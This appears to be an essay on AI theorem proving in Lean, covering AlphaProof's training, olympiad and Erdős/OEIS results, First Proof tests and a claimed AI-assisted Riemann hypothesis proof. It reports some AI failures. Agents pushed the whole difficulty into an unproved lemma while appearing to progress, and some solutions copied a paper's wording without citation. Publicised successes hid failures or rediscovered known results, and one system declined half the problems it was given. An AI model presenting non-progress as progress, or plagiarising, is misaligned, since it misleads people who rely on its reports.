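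Lean itself can provide some of that evidence. DeDeo and Duede recall an early formal proof of quadratic reciprocity, a classic theorem about primes, that used a definition under which there were no primes. The theorem was true because it applied to no numbers. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would have exposed the mistake. Formalizers call this *stress-testing* a definition, which means proving things that should follow from it and checking that it excludes what it should.

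Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof would not expose a definition that was too loose. If a definition covered every simple group, the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove.

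Sometimes a test can replace reading the definition. Lean users can prove that the real numbers form a complete ordered field and that any two such fields are essentially the same. A reader who accepts those properties does not need to know how the library constructs the reals, but she still has to read the properties and recognize them as the right ones. For most new concepts nobody has such a complete list of properties, and the person who writes the tests may share the misunderstanding of the person who wrote the definition. Sidharth Hariharan, who began the sphere-packing formalization, told DeDeo and Duede that some faults escape notice "till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

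### What error rate would be low enough

Small error rates add up over a theorem's definitions, as they do over the steps of a long proof in Kontorovich's calculation. If a statement needs 100 new definitions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per definition. Proofs and stress tests catch some errors, so the real requirement may be less strict, but a benchmark of 227 statements is far too small to measure a rate that low. Even if they found no errors, researchers would need to audit about 30,000 definitions to be reasonably confident of it.

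A smaller study could still show what kind of skill it takes to notice a wrong statement. It should use a few hundred statements from research papers published after the models were trained, including many that need concepts mathlib lacks. Some should contain slips in the original text, such as a missing hypothesis. Three groups would translate the statements into Lean and flag anything suspicious: AI systems, specialists in the field, and Lean programmers who have a written checklist but don't know the field. Judges would not know who had produced each translation.

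If the programmers made no more errors than the specialists, the convention view would be right about this skill. If only the AI systems matched the specialists, the skill could be learned from records even though nobody had managed to write it down. If the programmers and the AI systems both did well on clean statements but missed the slips in the original text, noticing those slips would still take a person who knows what the theorem should say. The judges would need each paper's author to tell them what the statement was supposed to mean, which is no longer possible for problem 124.

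## How AI systems learned to find proofs

Once a theorem has been stated faithfully, someone still has to prove it. Researchers have tried to give machines the skill of finding proofs in two ways: by writing the method down as a program, and by training a network on people's proofs and its own attempts.

### Gowers's motivated proofs

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has spent years trying to write down how people find proofs. In 2022 he wrote in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* that the Astera Institute would fund a small group to work on this for about three years. Machine learning was already making progress on theorem proving, but Gowers wanted to go back to older methods, work out the human process in detail, and program a computer to follow it.

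Gowers had done this before on a small scale. In *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output*, Ganesalingam and Gowers describe a program that solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, and wrote solutions that were hard to tell from a person's. In September 2022, Gowers explained the new group's first algorithm in *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*. It could find only fairly routine proofs.

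The group is after *motivated* proofs, which Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, defines as proofs presented so that readers can see where the ideas come from. Most published proofs don't do this. Suppose a textbook wants to show that 2x gets close to 6 as x gets close to 3. It begins "given ε > 0, let δ = ε/2", and the reader finds out only later why half of ε was the right choice. A motivated version leaves δ blank at first. If |x − 3| < δ, then

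|2x − 6| = 2|x − 3| < 2δ,

so it would be enough to have 2δ ≤ ε, and only now does the writer choose δ = ε/2.

In *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers describes a platform on which people will build proofs from standard moves like this one. Users can only select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus and accept or reject suggestions. They can't type in a particular δ, so they have to show how to arrive at it. Other moves include dropping an assumption to see whether the result still holds, trying a special case, and using a known theorem that is obviously relevant.

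Gowers says it is not easy to define when a theorem is obvious, in the sense that most mathematicians would think of it at once. For example, if f is a continuous function and one wants a z with f(z) = 1, most would think of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values. His rule of thumb is to describe the situation to ChatGPT without giving anything away, and to allow a theorem if it is among ChatGPT's first suggestions. In this example, the intermediate value theorem came second. The rule is practical, but it relies on a network trained on text for part of the skill that the project set out to state explicitly.

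The project has moved in the same direction. Gowers now hopes to collect about 1,000 motivated proofs in two years and train AI systems on them, which makes the database a better kind of record to learn from as well as an attempt to state a method. Gowers (2026) demonstrated a working prototype of the platform in March 2026, but it still lacked many of the features it needed. The project has made part of the skill explicit, since a student could learn something from the list of moves, but it has not produced a program that finds hard proofs.

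Gowers also gave a reason why AI systems might need this kind of database. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, as Klowden and Tao also point out, so he thought a model trained on them would learn only to make intelligent guesses and check them. He expected such models to become very good at questions the right expert would find fairly straightforward, but to stall before reaching research problems. This was too pessimistic. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Gowers was comparing a result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis.

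### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs mainly by attempting them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, modelled it on AlphaZero, the company's earlier program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaProof, a theorem replaces the starting position and tactics replace moves.

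The network began by imitating people. It trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) from computer code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 steps from mathlib's proofs, each of which paired the state of a proof with the tactic a person had used there.

AlphaProof needed far more problems to practise on than people had written in Lean. The developers used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, several times each, which gave them about 80 million formal statements. Experts had translated some 2,500 problems by hand as examples for Gemini, and had explained their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini's translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, it translated only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems correctly at the first attempt. These errors hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof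 could still practise on a mistranslated problem. It spent some of its attempts on proving statements and others on disproving them, so it could learn even from a translation that was false.

At each point in a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. Suppose the goal is to find a prime number larger than n. The network might suggest this tactic:

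```
let p := minFac (n! + 1)
```

The tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any whole number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1, so p must be larger than n. Gowers would call this step a rabbit out of a hat, since n! does not appear in the goal. Lean runs the tactic and returns the new state of the proof, and the network then suggests tactics for that state.

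Following every suggestion would take far too long, so a search procedure decides where to look next. Slightly simplified, it chooses the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1).

Here Q is close to 1 if few steps seem to remain after the tactic and close to 0 if many do. P is the probability that the network gave the tactic when it first saw the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the tactic, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a factor that grows slowly with N. Take c = 1 and N = 16. A tactic with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3 that the search has tried 11 times gets 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/12 = 0.6. Another with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.2, tried only twice, gets 0.4 + 0.2 × 4/3, or about 0.67. The search therefore goes back to the second tactic, which looks less promising but has been tried much less often.

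Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, but when a proof splits, only the longest branch counts. If the branches take 3 and 12 steps, it loses 12 points rather than 15. This favours short proofs and encourages the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The developers trained AlphaProof on the steps of searches that ended in a proof or disproof Lean accepted, and discarded the failed attempts. In this main stage of training, 90% of the steps in each round came from AlphaProof's own successes and 10% from mathlib. A scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and gave it more time on problems it had recently failed to solve. The stage used as much computing as one of Google's AI chips would do in 80,000 days.

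The practice raised the network's score and also taught it which lines were worth following, though nobody had given it a rule for that. The final version solved about 30% of past non-geometry olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further on the test problem itself. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and AlphaProof practised on these until it could solve the original. On the past olympiad problems, 12 hours of search on one chip solved 43.7%. The extra training raised this to 58.3% but took an average of 500 chip-days per problem. AlphaProof's strongest results therefore came from stated advice as well as learning, since the developers had shown Gemini 791 examples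 of useful variants based on well-known advice about problem solving. Simplifying and generalizing are also among Gowers's standard moves.

### The olympiads

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of that year's contest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

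AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the human contestants. It took two or three days to solve each of its three problems, and experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of those problems required finding an answer, such as all the functions with some property, before proving it correct. Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

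A year later several systems reached gold level. OpenAI used a general-purpose model that wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's time limits and scored 35 points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that former olympiad medallists graded the proofs for the company. Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, also in prose, and the olympiad certified its result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, the prover behind the solution of Erdős problem 124, reached gold level with proofs in Lean. People had to mark the prose proofs line by line, whereas Lean's kernel could check Aristotle's. All three systems missed Problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering most of a 2025 × 2025 grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible.

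The prose results show that a machine can find hard proofs without having Lean check each step along the way. They are less informative about training, where a prose system also needs some way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

By the end of 2025, competition problems were becoming too easy to separate the best systems. On that year's Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, two provers that write Lean solved all 12 problems and a third solved 11. The systems had many earlier competitions to learn from, and competition problems always have a solution that a talented student could find in a few hours, which isn't guaranteed for research problems.

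### Erdős problems and integer sequences

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published the first large test of formal proof search on open problems, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026). The company ran an AI agent on all 353 open Erdős problems that had a Lean statement in its collection. The agent solved 9, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of sequences and their known or suspected properties.

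One of the nine concerns whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 1, 3, 4 and 9, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 1, 4, 5 and 16. Erdős and his coauthors asked in 1996 what share of the whole numbers are sums of a number of the first kind and one of the second. The agent proved that the sums' share of the whole numbers from 1 to N falls below any given positive fraction for arbitrarily large values of N. Its proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4. The agent had first proved an easier version because the Lean statement used the wrong notion of density, and it proved the intended version after the researchers corrected the statement.

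The agent used Gemini to write partial proofs in Lean, other copies of Gemini to rank them, and an evolutionary procedure to choose which to develop further. It could also call AlphaProof to fill gaps. For comparison, Tsoukalas and colleagues built a simple agent in which Gemini wrote Lean code, read the error messages and tried again. To their surprise, it solved all nine problems too. The simple agent cost two to five times as much as the complex one on two of the harder problems, but about half as much on most of the rest. But they tried it only on problems that the complex agent had already solved, so the comparison can't show which would have solved more of the 353.

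Adamczewski (2026) later made a fairer comparison in *OEIS Open*, running simple agents on all 492 OEIS conjectures with newer models and a limit of $50 per conjecture. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, settled 147 (30%), more than three times as many as DeepMind's agent had. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random sample of 100. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent made a difference. The solve rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

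Adamczewski concludes that it may be better to give a model simple tools than to prescribe how it should work on a problem. The elaborate agents were built on their designers' ideas about how to organize a search for a proof, and on these problems a model that had learned more did better without those ideas. This is evidence that models gain more skill at finding proofs from learning than from stated methods. Each agent worked alone, so a mathematician's guidance can't explain the result.

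The difficulty of the problems is harder to assess. People had proposed the conjectures and nobody had recorded a proof, but Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the conjectures, and nearly half concerned sequences whose entries in the encyclopedia listed no links or references.

Reported costs are also misleadingly low when they cover only the successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues give a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem solved. If an attempt costs $300 whether or not it succeeds, 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each solution. The real figure was probably higher, since a failed search ran until it hit its limit. Opus 4.8 averaged $10 for each OEIS conjecture it settled. If every failure used up its $50, the cost including failures would be about $127 for each one settled, which is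 still low.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians started the First Proof project to test AI systems on current research problems with unpublished solutions. Its first paper, *First Proof* (2026), limits the test to the last and best-specified stage of research, in which somebody has already chosen the question and the framework. The first batch, in February 2026, consisted of ten lemmas that the organizers had recently proved. Experts judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, according to Liu. The trial was informal, so anyone could take part and nobody checked how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *first proof submissions* that its staff had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

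For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four systems ten problems and 24 hours, and did not let them ask questions. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least one solution passed for seven of the problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven basically right.

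The organizers first tried candidate problems on several models and ended up with ten that none of those models had solved, so the selection, if anything, worked against the machines. It also helped them in one respect, because every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. A researcher who picks an open problem doesn't know whether a proof exists, let alone a short one.

One system solved a problem about random processes with an argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting the contributor's published proof of a similar result. Several of these solutions copied phrases and even labels from his paper without citing it, which Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have called plagiarism in a human submission. Adapting a known proof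 is ordinary mathematical work, so the systems still succeeded at finding a proof, though they sometimes depended closely on one person's text.

The results of the third batch came out in October, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores:

| System | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
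| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems. Humanize used a model whose weights anyone can download. The problems and scoring had changed since June, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. But the best system solved nearly all of a new set of research problems under the organizers' control and without human help.

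ProofCouncil is a *harness*, a program that calls existing models many times and organizes their work. Liu describes others that imitate the way mathematicians work together. In one, a model writes a proof and a second model referees it until no objections remain. In another, modeled on a research group, several agents add to a shared store of verified facts. A later version of this design found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry in 20 hours, after GPT-6 Astra had failed even with an expert's guidance. Liu helped to build these systems and chose the examples, so they show that harnesses can help but not how often. Any supervisor could state the advice these harnesses follow, such as "have someone else check it" and "keep a list of what you have established," in a sentence. Such advice made no difference on the OEIS conjectures but seems to help on longer problems, where a model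 has more chances to go wrong.

### OpenAI's results and the failures behind them

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company said the tokens needed to find all the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The solutions included the first example of a *non-sofic group*, an algebraic structure that nobody had been able to build or rule out. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had also tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many in its announcement.

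Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five of them in a day. This suggests that models already in use could have produced some of the results months earlier if anyone had asked. It also shows how useful a list of solved problems is. OpenAI's announcement had just identified ten problems within a model's reach, which someone choosing from thousands of famous questions would not have known how to pick out.

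OpenAI's release in October is easier to interpret because the company said how many problems it had tried. An internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. If each family settles about one problem, the success rate was roughly 9%. According to Liu, about half the manuscripts were unverified when released. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. The model would usually fail on a randomly chosen open problem, though a reader who saw only the list of successes might conclude that it could solve almost anything.

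A 9% success rate is compatible with considerable skill, since human mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they try, and they don't publish those attempts either. This selective publication distorts estimates of how reliable the skill is and which problems it can solve. The OEIS and First Proof results are better evidence on both questions, because outsiders set the problems in advance and counted the failures.

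An AI system can also appear to have discovered a result that it only found in existing work. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found papers that already contained the solutions (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which Thomas Bloom of the Erdős problems website had not known about. After the August results, some researchers suspected that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Such borrowing is much harder to check than borrowing from a published source, and a formal proof can't settle the question because the kernel doesn't record where an idea came from.

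### Looking for a "nose"

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written after the August results, Gowers (2026) tried to work out what kind of skill the systems had. He called the results extraordinarily impressive, but noticed that nearly all the most famous ones were examples or counterexamples. He also noticed that experts were often amazed at first, then decided that the approach was not especially new and that the right person could have found it with a small hint.

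Gowers tentatively suggested that language models do well where the best method is to try a lot of fairly standard ideas until one works, because they know a huge amount of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. To find an example of this kind, one can run through the standard examples, choose an object at random, or build one piece by piece. Other methods need more judgement. A mathematician may make a guess, work out exactly why it fails, and use the reason to choose the next guess. Or she may try to prove that no example exists, in order to see where the proof breaks down. Gowers thinks people keep such searches manageable with a "nose" for whether they are getting anywhere.

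He found that ChatGPT lacked this nose when he discussed open problems with it. It often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times with no progress. Two groups studying other systems saw something similar. When DeepMind's agent failed on an Erdős problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues often found that it had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the original problem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. The First Proof referees complained of solutions that treated the routine parts meticulously but hurried over the hardest step. In each case the work looked like progress, but a person with a good nose would have noticed that the hard part was still unresolved.

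Gowers suspected that a sense of which steps are worth trying was hard to learn from published proofs. He also thought that a machine had less need to learn it, because it could search so much faster than a person. But AlphaProof's network learned to find proofs with far less search, on problems for which it could make millions of scored attempts. This sense can therefore be learned through practice for competition problems. Useful feedback is rarer in research, where it may take weeks to tell whether an attempt is making progress.

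Gowers expected the gap to close, perhaps within a year or two. He said he would be convinced if a model produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the *cap-set problem*, in which a short polynomial argument went further than decades of work by other methods. The pattern he had noticed soon weakened. In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis with an expert's guidance, and this result is a theorem about infinitely many numbers, not a counterexample.

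### Learning from text and learning from feedback

All the strongest provers were trained on a great deal of human mathematics. The learning view predicts that they would absorb what mathematicians know from the traces it left in their writing. Someone could object that this is all they did, and that they have no independent skill. That objection fits the learning view but counts against the bolder claim that machines can find proofs without any help from the human tradition.

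AlphaProof had a lot of human help. It trained on human text and proofs, and mathlib's proofs stayed in its training data to the end. It worked on problems that people had posed and could cite any theorem in mathlib. Feedback then took it far beyond imitating human proofs, but it still had limits. When Tsoukalas and colleagues tried AlphaProof on its own on the nine Erdős problems, it solved none of them. Gemini, which had trained on much more text, solved all nine using Lean's error messages. The additional text may explain the difference, but Gemini was also a different kind of system and could plan in ordinary language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human text.

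Researchers had already shown that a prover can learn something from feedback without any human proofs. In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018) built a prover that had almost no built-in knowledge of how to search and learned from its own attempts. It solved over 40% more unseen problems than a basic prover that took the same number of steps. People still supplied the problems, which were much easier than those in the 2026 tests.

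A modern prover might be trained the same way, with no human proofs at all, since AlphaZero learned chess and Go without studying human games. But a board game has one starting position, whereas a prover needs millions of different statements to work on, and someone has to choose them. A library such as mathlib also supplies human knowledge, because a prover can cite the intermediate value theorem without having to discover it, and the library's theorems show which facts people have found worth proving. A strict experiment would remove the library's lemmas along with the proofs, and leave only the definitions and a long list of statements to prove, from very easy to very hard.

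If that prover succeeded, finding proofs would not depend on anything mathematicians pass on in their proofs, and Collins's collective knowledge would not be essential to it. If the prover arrived at the intermediate value theorem and used it constantly, mathematicians' reliance on that theorem would reflect the subject and not just their training. If it got equally good results from lemmas nobody had thought of, more of mathematicians' sense of a natural step would turn out to be habit.

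Failure would be harder to interpret, because the human proofs might contain judgement that feedback can't replace, or the untrained prover might find too few proofs at the start to learn from. To tell these apart, one could train two copies of a network on proofs of the same theorems, using proofs written by people for one copy and long, clumsy proofs from a brute-force search for the other. Both would then practise for the same length of time. If the copy trained on human proofs stayed ahead, it would have gained something from the way people chose their steps. Gowers has suggested a related test, in which researchers partly shield weaker models from the literature and see what kinds of problem they can still solve.

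All of these experiments would still need people to notice what a model gets wrong, write new examples and choose the next problems. DeepMind's experts did this for AlphaProof's translator, and a panel of about three Lean specialists regularly judged its output. The translator still learned from examples and scores, but a specialist who studies a learner's mistakes and prepares the next exercises does much of what a supervisor does. AI companies publish little about how much of this work goes into their latest models. The controlled tests show that a trained model can find research-level proofs without human help, but not how many mathematicians helped to train it.

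## Whether a checked proof gives people understanding

Kevin Buzzard thinks a person understands a result only if they can work it out again from the idea behind it. As a small example, he told Fortune (2026) that if somebody said 131 times 137 was four million, he would know without a calculator that this was wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. A calculator would give the right answer, 17,947, but not that reason.

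Lean's acceptance of a proof establishes that the theorem is true, but like a calculator's answer, it need not help people understand why. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs that Lean accepted before anyone, including the people who had worked on them, could have reconstructed them from the underlying idea.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the function's zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. If so, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had tried OpenAI's ten problems on Claude in August, released a proof on 20 November. The proof also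 covers a generalized hypothesis about primes in progressions such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

Torres reports that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. Maier (2026) adds in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the dated steps in Alpöge's announcement run from 6 October to 16 November.

The argument comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogous result for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as (x − 2)³ vanishes three times over at x = 2. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating multiplicity by a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one group into a similar function on another. For a sum over the primes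 up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge had supplied the analogy and steered Claude towards a setting where it might work, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines with no comments, together with a four-page note. He admitted in the note that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument. Within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof by Buzzard's four questions, and they left other mathematicians to explain the new ideas. Fukui (2026) points out in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers when the communities certified the proof.

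Alpöge had said that a written version existed but ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he corrected this three days later, saying that the number was a "joke" and that the document had about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had let it grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he bet that most of it was unnecessary. Even 60,000 pages would take more than three years to read at fifty pages a day.

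### What people have extracted from it

The mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that new connections between branches of mathematics almost certainly lie somewhere in the code, but "no one knows where or what". She calls this the extraction problem.

Readers have made the most progress with the end of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the proof in fourteen components and separates one hard estimate from the steps that lead from it to the theorem. Those steps are not too difficult to sketch. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The proof studies sums like

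G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs over the whole numbers up to y and γ is a constant, about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the expected size of the sum, so G(y) measures how irregular the primes are. Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to G(y), and if the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like y to the power β. When every β is ½, the waves together stay within about 0.046√y of a constant. A zero with β = 0.7 would add a wave that grows like y to the power 0.7. Since a wave goes up as well as down, G(y) would sometimes rise far above √y.

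Slightly simplified, it is therefore enough to show that such sums never rise much above √y over certain long ranges of y. That rules out zeros to the right of the line, and therefore also to the left, because any zeros off the line come in pairs on opposite sides of it.

The hard part is the upper bound, which the proof obtains using the chains of theta lifts, and no readable account has yet worked through it. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a bound of this kind and two other estimates. It then reduces the bound to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 2 December Olga Holtz published a much shorter derivation, which starts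 from an average of a prime sum over fourth powers. Holtz (2026) states in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

After two weeks, mathematicians could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the estimate holds. The part they could explain was the part they came closest to being able to work out themselves. Two weeks is a very short time for a proof of this size, though, and many people want to understand it. Three mathematicians have proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, partly to produce a readable proof. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

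Meanwhile the Lean proof became far shorter. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of about 76,000. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) compares a copy of the 300,000-line version that the Lean community had adopted and extended with a copy of the original that volunteers had tidied up. It examines whether the newer version could have been produced by deleting material the proof didn't need. Such deletion would have removed less than 3% of the tidied code. Only 47 of the newer version's 26,018 definitions and theorems matched anything in the older one, and nine of those 47 were fixed in advance as part of the task. Definitions and theorems averaged about 13.5 lines in both versions, but the older one had more than thirty times as many.

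The new proof is thirty times shorter than the known one, so a reader has far less to get through, but its length isn't evidence of understanding, as people would usually take it to be if a mathematician had found it. Sernau warns in the notes that the short version has passed only machine checks and that no mathematician has read it through, and how people and Claude divided the work is not public. Claude may have found a more concise argument without making it any clearer to a person.

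### Proofs at different stages of digestion

Terence Tao calls a proof *digested* when people have worked through it and can explain it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new results from most to least digested. All three involved Alpöge and extensive use of AI.

A theorem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, ranked first. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time even when no outside force acts on it. The same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, ranked second. People could technically read this paper, and it had a clear strategy, which was to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller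 scales and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. But Tao thought the proof needed more work to be properly written. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ranked last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, although Alpöge could at least answer questions.

Tao ranked the three results by how much a person could learn from them. All three came with Lean proofs, so a successful check would not have distinguished them.

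On 6 December the algebraic geometers Bhargav Bhatt and János Kollár posted code for a proof whose author nobody can ask for an explanation. The proof concerns *resolution of singularities*, which means replacing a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one that matches it everywhere else. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at x = y = 0. Setting x = t² and y = t³ describes the same curve by a number t that runs along a smooth line. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a replacement always exists for shapes defined over number systems like the real or complex numbers. The new code covers positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0, and mixed characteristic, which combines the two kinds of arithmetic.

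In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) report that a person who wishes to remain anonymous, at least for now, sent them about 4.5 million lines of Lean code and authorized them to share it. They report that the code compiled on their computer over several days. With it they posted five PDF files explaining some of the results. A language model wrote these files entirely by looking through the code. Bhatt and Kollár had taken only a quick look at the files, and they don't guarantee that the files are correct or that they match the code. They claim no mathematical contribution of their own.

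That answers only one of Buzzard's four questions, whether the code compiles. Bhatt and Kollár don't say that they have compared the formal statements with what geometers mean by resolution. That comparison is a separate task and probably a slow one.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians worried about losing the knowledge behind a proof long before AI could write one. Their usual example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a system of symmetries, such as the rotations of a square. All finite groups are built from simple ones, a little like whole numbers are built from primes. According to Fukui, the original proof fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read the whole of it. Group theorists announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen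 Smith closed it with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

The historian Alma Steingart studied the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups in *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012). She found that their techniques circulated mainly through personal contact and close teaching relationships. The published papers were a kind of shorthand for arguments specialists had already settled among themselves. From the 1980s the proof therefore risked what Steingart calls "uninvention". The papers would survive, but once the specialists were gone, nobody would know how to find them all and fit them together. Group theorists responded by starting a second, more orderly proof, which they are still writing.

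Axiom's Lean version, announced in November 2026, removes much of that danger. The code contains every step, and a program can list everything a theorem depends on, so nobody has to know which articles to look for. A gap like the one that lasted until 2004 would have shown up immediately as a missing proof.

Formalizing an argument can also teach something to the person who does it. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal reviewer suggested that he formalize it. With AI agents doing most of the typing, he found that the last step relied on a claim he had neither stated nor proved. His manuscript showed that certain polynomials were not squares of other polynomials, but the last step required that their values never be square numbers. The first does not imply the second. For example, t² +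 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

Someone who receives finished code does not get that experience. The code for the classification contains every case, but it need not explain why group theorists divided the groups into those cases, which methods they tried first, or which techniques are worth using elsewhere. According to Steingart, group theorists passed much of this knowledge from person to person. Interviews, lecture notes or a good introduction could preserve it, but Lean can accept a proof without it.

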